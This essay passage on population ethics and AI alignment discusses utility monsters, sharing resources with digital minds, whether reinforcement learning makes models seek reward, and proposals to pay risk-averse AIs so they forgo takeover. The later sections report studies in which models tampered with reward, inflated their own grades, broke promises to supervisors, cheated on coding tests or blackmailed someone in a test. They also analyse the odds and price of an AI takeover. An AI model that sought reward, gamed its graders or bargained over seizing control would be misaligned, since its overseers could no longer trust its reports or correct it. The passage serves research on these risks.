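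Average views can also be dangerous for ordinary people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers a powerful AI system that maximizes the average well-being of people alive at each moment. The system would prefer a small population and might use anything from birth control to killing to get one. Parfit instead averages over everyone who ever lives, so killing a happy person usually lowers the average. But a system maximizing this average would still have a reason to prevent the birth of anyone likely to be less happy than average.

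Rejecting the total view doesn't necessarily avoid the Repugnant Conclusion either. Suppose a million people have lives worth 100. A second world adds another million people, far away, with lives worth 40. It doesn't seem worse than the first, because the extra lives are good and harm nobody. In a third world, all two million people have lives worth 75. That seems better than the second, since it has more total well-being and no inequality. So the third world isn't worse than the first, even though everyone in it is worse off than the original million were. Repeating these steps leads to enormous populations with lives barely worth living.

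*Prioritarians* hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who gets it is. For example, they might add up the square roots of everyone's well-being. Suppose each unit of resources gives a monster 1,000 of well-being or lifts one person from 0 to 1. A total utilitarian gives the monster everything. The prioritarian compares the person's gain of 1 with the monster's marginal gain,

$$\frac{d}{dr}\sqrt{1000\,r} \approx \frac{15.8}{\sqrt{r}},$$

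which falls below 1 after 250 units. In a world of a million units, the monster gets 250 and people get the rest.

If each unit could instead create a new digital mind with a well-being of 1,000, each mind would add about 31.6 to the prioritarian's sum, while each person adds 1. The prioritarian would then use every unit for digital minds. Giving priority to the worse off therefore limits how much goes to a single mind with enormous well-being, but it offers people little protection when the resources could create many very good lives.

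Chappell uses prioritarianism to explain why Nozick's case seems so damning. He imagines a monster that can't die and suffers terribly at every moment. Any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare the monster a year of agony. If the resources don't yet belong to anyone, giving them all to the monster seems right. So one being's interests can outweigh everyone else's, and Nozick's monster may bother us only because it is already well off.

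People might still disagree with Chappell about milder cases. Suppose the monster's well-being is −220 and nine other people are at −200. Each of ten resources could relieve 2 units of the monster's suffering or 1 unit of someone else's. Giving the monster all ten puts everyone at −200, while sharing them equally leaves the monster at −218 and the others at −199. Some people prefer to share, but Chappell thinks that would be unfair to the one in greatest need. Prioritarians also face a version of the monster objection, because on their view the slightest relief for a miserable enough being could justify great harm to everyone else.

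*Group prioritarianism* gives priority to worse-off groups instead of individuals. Let digital minds be $k$ times as efficient as humans, let $x$ be the human share of resources, and add the square roots of the two groups' total well-being:

$$\sqrt{k(1-x)} + \sqrt{x}.$$

This is highest when $x = 1/(1+k)$. Humans get about 0.1 percent of the resources if digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient, and about 0.01 percent if they are 10,000 times as efficient. With logarithms instead of square roots, humans get half in both cases. Unlike ordinary prioritarianism, this view always leaves humanity some resources, however many digital minds there are.

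The result depends mostly on how the groups are drawn, though. Humans lose their protection if everyone belongs to one group, and the view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group. Engineers could also weaken humanity's claim by designing new kinds of mind. With logarithms, the human share drops from a half to a fifty-first if 50 kinds of digital mind each count as a group. Without an independent reason for drawing the groups in a particular way, this looks more like a way to get the answer we want than an explanation of why that answer is right.

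### Does value keep rising with resources?

Another way to limit the demand is to say that additional good things eventually add little to the value of the world. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask on which moral views a future could be good enough without being the best we could achieve. They set the value of extinction at 0 and that of one of the best feasible futures at 1, and call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5.

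About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value is linear in resources, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way is worth about one 20-billionth as much as the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of matter to be far better than nearly all others, so even a happy civilization that spans the universe could miss most of the possible value. In one survey they cite, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

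This demand can still apply if value is bounded. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that if the bound applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small by comparison that value is almost linear over the range we can affect, so we should act as if it were linear.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument works for some bounded views but not all of them, depending on how value grows with the total amount of good, $r$. Suppose other civilizations have already produced a million units of good, and we can add 100 or 200. If value is $r/(r+100)$, adding 200 is almost exactly twice as good as adding 100, as the argument implies. If value is $1-e^{-r/100}$, adding 200 is only 1.37 times as good, however much good already exists elsewhere.

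The bound could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. Suppose a utopia around one star gets halfway to the maximum. The other $10^{22}$ or so stars can add no more than the first did, so the demand for resources is low. But if the view puts separate, similar bounds on good and bad things, a single star system's worth of suffering takes away half of the maximum. A civilization spread across $10^{22}$ stars would not be mostly great if it used just one part in $10^{22}$ of its resources for bad things. An agent with this view might want few stars for its own projects but still try to control all of them to prevent suffering.

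The most easily satisfied views subtract the bad from the good before applying the bound. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these views implausible because tiny changes can matter far too much. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, adding one utopia around a single star would turn a future as bad as extinction into a mostly great one. They conclude that most plausible views are hard to satisfy, meaning that a great future is difficult to reach, but it doesn't follow that every plausible view requires endless resources.

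Judging an outcome to be best also doesn't justify every way of bringing it about. Someone could accept that a universe full of super-beneficiaries would be better than ours and still hold that killing or robbing people to create it is wrong. This constraint would protect people from violence, but not from losing a fair competition for matter and energy that nobody owns yet.

### Leaving a ten-thousandth for humans

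Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent of resources and humans get 0.01 percent. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might be at least 90 percent as good for humans as having everything, because the total resources would be so vast.

Mathers points out that they don't explain the 90 percent. That figure depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping people. Dividing the power output of $10^{20}$ stars equally among ten billion people would give each person about $4 \times 10^{34}$ times the 100 watts that a human body runs on. The table shows how much of the benefit people would keep if they got only a ten-thousandth of that.

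| If a person's well-being is proportional to | Benefit kept |
|---|---|
| resources | 0.01% |
| the square root of resources | 1% |
| the logarithm of resources, starting from 100 watts | about 88% |
| a bounded function already close to its ceiling | almost 100% |

The compromise is therefore good for people if more resources soon stop helping them much. But if people could keep enlarging their minds and becoming proportionally happier, as Bostrom considered possible in 2003, they would lose nearly everything they could have had without the compromise.

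Uncertainty about who will prevail gives both sides a reason to agree in advance. Suppose humans and super-beneficiaries each have an even chance of getting everything without an agreement, and a utilitarian puts almost no value on humans getting everything. The agreement raises the utilitarian's expected result from about 50 to 99.99 percent of the best possible and, if Shulman and Bostrom's figure is right, the human result from 50 to 90 percent. The utilitarian should refuse only if super-beneficiaries have more than a 99.99 percent chance of winning without it.

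Uncertainty about morality supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In an illustration by Moorhouse and MacAskill, a pleasant society limited to our solar system is worth 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded views. If we give the three views equal weight, its average value is 0.53, so it is as good as a 53 percent chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on all three views. If the gap matters billions of times more on the unbounded view, that view almost entirely determines the average.

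The agreement would be hard to keep once digital minds vastly outnumber people. If everyone had an equal basic income, rapid copying of digital minds could push it below what a human needs to survive. Mathers replies that equal treatment doesn't require equal payments, since many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. Voting is harder to fix this way, because a large majority of digital voters could change the rules on payments and property.

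Shulman and Bostrom argue that limits on copying needn't discriminate against digital minds. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably restrict the practice or require parents to show they could support the children. If people could duplicate themselves before an election, the duplicates might have to share one vote. Applying the same rules to software seems fair, as long as the reason for them is its ability to copy itself rather than what it is made of.

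Another safeguard would be to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to keep the agreement and pass on its rules to their successors. They would have a reason to protect the human share even if they no longer needed anything from humans. However, humans would have designed the preferences behind their consent, and many people would object to parents who engineered their children to accept a smaller inheritance.

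## Evidence from AI models, and proposals to satisfy or bargain with them

An agreement to share resources with AI systems is likely to last only if the systems would rather keep it than break it, which depends on what training has made them want. Most current language models go through reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader's scores serve as the reward. If this teaches them to want high scores, they satisfy the second premise of the argument for endless acquisition, that the agent wants the reward.

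### Does training with reward create a desire for it?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that training an agent with reward usually doesn't make it want reward. On his account, a robot rewarded for picking up trash learns to care about trash. Suppose the robot later works out that pressing a certain button delivers its reward. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the robot would expect to collect less trash afterward, so it has a reason to leave the button alone.

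Turner argued that even though training selects for agents that get high reward, it need not eventually produce one that pursues reward. Evolution likewise selected for animals that spread their genes, but didn't produce animals with that goal. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a red object, training equally favors an agent that likes red objects and one that wants reward.

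Turner's argument depends on the kind of agent. He had in mind algorithms that adjust an agent's behavior without building a world model for planning, and he accepted that AIXI would seize its reward. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. The reply is most convincing for agents that predict the reward from each plan and choose the plan with the highest predicted reward.

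Turner has since withdrawn one part of the case, the claim that training can't reinforce thoughts about reward because an agent can't have them early in training. This holds for a robot that starts with no knowledge, but a language model has read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it reasons that the grader will probably check something and then gets a high score, training can strengthen that way of reasoning.

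Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to a finished task. Cheating on the task, for example by writing code that hard-codes the test answers, doesn't count against this prediction. In an Anthropic experiment, researchers led a Claude model step by step toward rewriting its own reward function, and it did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. This fits the prediction, though the model was much less capable than current ones.

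*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, uses a mathematical model to predict when an agent will come to reason about reward instead of using task-specific methods. The agent takes one of these two approaches in each attempt at a task, and the approach that scores better becomes more common. The agent also improves at what it practices, and practice on one task carries over to similar ones.

Suppose practice at reasoning about reward on one task counts a tenth as much toward each other task. Training on 100 tasks then gives this habit 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as much effective practice per task as training on one. A trick that works on only one task gains nothing from practice on the others. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could therefore start out very rare and still take over if the training tasks were diverse enough. Each time reward-seeking was made ten times rarer at the start, the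 number of tasks needed for it to take over grew by a roughly constant factor.

The result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that such reasoning carries over between tasks at least as well as other skills. The second assumption is doubtful, because useful skills such as arithmetic also carry over well. The essay proposes experiments to test the model but doesn't report any.

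### Models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying movie reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news articles. In one condition, a model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In another, it graded itself, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In the third, it didn't grade itself.

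When Llama's self-grades determined its reward on the summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external grading and no self-grades, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control over the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the 0.92 gap and ordinary overconfidence for the rest. The gap was much smaller for movie reviews, where the right answer is clearer.

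These models wireheaded, but that doesn't show that they wanted reward. Training may simply have strengthened the habit of writing a high number, as Turner's account would predict. The study didn't test whether either model would do anything else to get or protect its reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that wants to do the job. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader:

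1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one coding style and another party prefers the opposite. The other party could be users, OpenAI's leadership or European law.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.

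The difference between the two copies measures how far the model sides with the grader:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers the style} - \text{rate when the other party does}.$$

The documents described each party's preferences but never showed an AI system acting on them, so the model couldn't simply copy the behavior.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average grader gap grew as training went on. The gaps between pairs of other parties changed much less.

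They then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

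The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading those that said the grader rewards finishing. The rate changed much more when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that graders mainly reward finished tasks.

Training a model to cheat also increased the gap. The safety group Redwood Research had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. Its average grader gap on one style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, rose only from 2 to 15 points.

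This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue what it thinks its grader rewards. However, the trend comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The method also can't be used to distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to avoid being modified. Reading the model's reasoning may not settle the question. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that speculated at such length about what its testers wanted it to think that its reasoning would fit almost any interpretation.

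The results support the premise that an agent may want reward, but not that its capacity for reward grows with compute. The o3 versions differed in how much training they had received, not in how much hardware they could run on. If a grader's maximum score is 1, a model can't get more than 1 per task, however large its computer is.

### Preferences in larger models

Comparisons between models of different capability bear more directly on the question of capacity. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent. More capable models had more coherent and stronger preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the same in 20 models that had to start work on whichever task they chose. The more capable models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C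 and C to A. They were also more averse to long versions of tedious tasks, such as alphabetical sorting, compared with creative ones.

A "stronger" preference in these studies is one that a model acts on more reliably. Wang and colleagues used a standard model of choice in which each option has a value $v$ and

$$P(\text{choose A over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}}.$$

Suppose a small model chooses A over B 73 percent of the time. The formula puts A ahead by 1. A larger model likes A and B exactly as much as the small one does, but its choices are half as random, so it picks A 88 percent of the time. The formula puts A ahead by 2. A preference can therefore seem to double in strength just because the model chooses more consistently.

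In 2024, Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues tested whether language models would give up points in a game to avoid pain or gain pleasure. The researchers only stated in words that a choice would bring pain or pleasure. Some models gave up points once the stated intensity was high enough, which shows that they can use a description of pain in a decision, but not that they feel pain.

Later researchers have looked for "functional" well-being, meaning states that play some of the roles of pleasure and pain whether or not the model feels anything. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (Ren et al., 2026) is the study most relevant to model size. According to Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), Ren's team gave 56 models pairs of conversations, formatted as if the model had taken part in them, and asked each model which one had made it happier. The team also asked the models to rate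 single conversations from 1 to 7. Larger models' choices were more coherent and agreed better with their ratings. The correlation between choices and ratings averaged 0.47 across 42 models.

Larger models also scored as less happy than smaller ones from the same company. The score is the share of conversations that weren't clearly negative, so it doesn't measure how good the best conversations were. Two beings with very different ranges of intensity could therefore have the same score.

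Ren's team raised models' measured well-being without adding hardware, by optimizing text and images to be as appealing as possible to a model. In some contrived tests, models chose such a text over saving a human life. A model can choose a description of happiness without being happy, but if these choices did reflect pleasure, they would suggest that the right input can matter more than a larger computer.

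Williams argues that experiments like these don't yet separate functional pleasure and pain from preferences, judgments about what is good, or role-play. For example, researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to different emotions. The main dimension along which these patterns varied correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. However, the model used the same patterns for its own character, users and people in stories. Strengthening either the "happy" or the "sad" pattern made the model less likely to blackmail someone in a test, so pleasantness alone didn't explain the behavior.

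Such states can still affect what a model does. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers increased several signs of frustration in the model and made it more likely to break rules.

None of this research measures felt intensity. Nobody knows whether the models feel anything, and even if they do, ratings from 1 to 7 can't show whether one model's 7 is more intense than another's, just as people's pain ratings can't. A forced choice shows only which option a model prefers. Internal activity depends on how each network is built, so a reading of 10 in one model needn't indicate a stronger feeling than a reading of 5 in another.

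### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

Developers can bargain with an AI without knowing whether it feels anything. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. If such an AI had goals its developers didn't intend, a modest payment might be enough to stop it from rebelling.

Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of taking over everything and gets nothing if it fails. People offer it a share $x$ of all resources to cooperate, and it trusts them to pay. With $u(0)=0$, it accepts if

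$$u(x) > \tfrac12\,u(1).$$

If its utility is linear, $x$ has to be more than half of everything. Now suppose $u(r) = r/(r+k)$, where $k$ is a millionth of all resources. The condition becomes

$$\frac{x}{x+k} > \frac{1}{2(1+k)}, \quad\text{so}\quad x > \frac{k}{1+2k} \approx 0.000001.$$

About a millionth of all resources is enough, because it already gives the AI half of the utility that everything would.

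The essay recommends a different curve, $1-e^{-\alpha w}$, where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. An AI with this curve doesn't become more willing to gamble as it gets richer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, an AI that saw a 50 percent chance of a successful takeover and only a 51 percent chance of getting paid would cooperate for about \$394. If it discounts future payments by 10 percent a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. With $\alpha$ 10,000 times smaller, the price rises to about \$3.94 million, or roughly \$1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for very capable AI labor.

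If each copy of an AI cares only about its own payment, people have to pay every copy. A million copies at 10 cents a day would cost \$100,000 a day, which is probably much less than their work would be worth.

No payment works if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. The essay therefore doesn't rely on bargaining to restrain extremely powerful AIs. It suggests making deals with earlier AIs, which could reveal any unintended goals they have and help make later systems safe.

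Developers could train this attitude by rewarding a model for making the choices the curve implies. With $\alpha = 0.01$, \$40 for certain has a utility of 0.33, and an even chance of \$100 or nothing has an expected utility of 0.32, so the model should take the \$40. The essay gives two reasons for cautious optimism. Such choices are easy to grade accurately, and a wide range of values of $\alpha$ would work. But if $\alpha$ is too high, an AI could be so risk-averse that it would rather steal \$10 with a 99 percent chance of success than accept a 51 percent chance of \$394.

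The results from o3 suggest one way this training could fail. A model that seeks high scores might take the \$40 because it expects the grader to reward that choice, then gamble on a takeover that would leave no grader in charge. Choices about small sums also may not predict choices about large ones well. Even with the much smaller $\alpha$, an AI is almost neutral about risking \$1,000 but very reluctant to risk millions, so tests would have to involve large stakes that the model believed were real.

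Later training could also undo risk aversion by accident, for example if developers rewarded a model for making as much money as possible on average. The essay argues that risk-averse preferences seem stable when the AI reflects on them, but that stability wouldn't protect them from further training.

### Satisfying preferences that cost little

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying nearly all of an AI's existing wants that take few resources to satisfy, as long as nobody catches the AI undermining human control. Societies are similarly safer when people can get food honestly, because most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

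A desire for high scores could take very few resources to satisfy. If an AI wants a reward of 1 for each task, developers can record a 1 and even use it to update a copy of the model that they never deploy. The tendency that Højmark's team measured may therefore be less dangerous than a desire for power, unless the AI wants high scores as a means to power.

To find the right payment, developers would offer an AI a choice between some reward $S$ for certain and a 99 percent chance of whatever cheap outcome it wants most, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They would adjust $S$ until the AI was indifferent, then give it $S$ after every task in which it appeared to cooperate, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. For the sake of these preferences alone, rebellion would then be worthwhile only if

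$$P(\text{success}) > 0.99 \times P(\text{developers keep paying}).$$

An AI that was 95 percent sure of being paid would need about a 94 percent chance of success.

Redwood Research admits several limits. A vastly more powerful AI might be confident enough to rebel anyway, and any AI might doubt that developers will keep rewarding it. An AI could also hide more ambitious goals. If 90 percent of its unintended motivation took few resources to satisfy and 10 percent was a desire for power, satisfying the 90 percent could leave the desire for power to drive its behavior, though the AI would still have something to lose if people caught it. An AI might also put less effort into its work once it was sure of its reward. Developers could test for this before using the method widely.

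Finding out what an AI wants may be the biggest practical obstacle to satisfying or bargaining with it. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to choose in one of two trials of the procedure. In the other, it reluctantly chose a donation to charity but doubted that it had stable preferences at all. That answer could be honest, or the model might have given it because it thought its developers would disapprove of hidden wants.

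### If the AI's capacity grows

Both proposals are harder to carry out if an AI wants reward for itself and could have more of it on a larger computer. Suppose the AI would spend its share $r$ of all resources on enlarging its own mind. The table shows the share people would have to offer it, assuming it trusts them and gets nothing from a failed takeover. As before, $k$ is a millionth.

| Utility from a share $r$ | Offer if takeover has a 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
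|---|---|---|---|
| $r/(r+k)$ | 0.0001% | 0.0009% | 0.01% |
| $\log(1+r/k)$ | 0.1% | 25% | 87% |
| $\sqrt{r}$ | 25% | 81% | 98% |
| $r$ | 50% | 90% | 99% |

If an AI's capacity for reward levels off early, as in the first row, a small share of resources is still enough to strike a bargain with it. If its capacity grows with the square root of its compute, an AI with only a 50% chance of taking over would still want more than a quarter of all resources.

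Training an AI to be risk-averse about resources could in principle solve this, because each extra unit would matter less to the AI however it used its resources. But *Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that a real AI's preferences will depend partly on what its wealth can achieve. An AI might care little about a second million dollars while money only buys more of the same reward, then care a lot once it learns that money could buy a larger mind.

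Suppose people pay the AI but don't let it buy hardware, and its utility can't exceed 1 at its present size. If a successful takeover would let it reach a utility of $m$, a 50% chance of success is worth $m/2$. If $m$ is above 2, no payment of this kind can match that. People could pay in compute instead, but that might also make the AI better at taking over.

Redwood Research's proposal works well for an AI that only wants a score of 1 on each task, since a bigger computer wouldn't raise that score. It works less well for an AI whose capacity for reward grows with compute. Suppose developers give such an AI 99 percent of the maximum reward it can have now, and a larger machine would make that maximum 100 times as large. The AI then gets less than 1 percent of what it could have, so a takeover with a 1 percent chance of success would give it slightly more expected reward than cooperating.

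The procedure for choosing $S$ might not reveal this, because it compares $S$ only with things that developers can cheaply provide. An AI could seem satisfied in every test and still prefer a larger mind to anything it was offered. Developers would have to include extra hardware among the options and repeat the test whenever they gave the AI more hardware. An AI that cared only about the fraction of its capacity it had filled would not pose this problem, but none of the experiments on preferences or well-being tested whether an AI cares only about that fraction.
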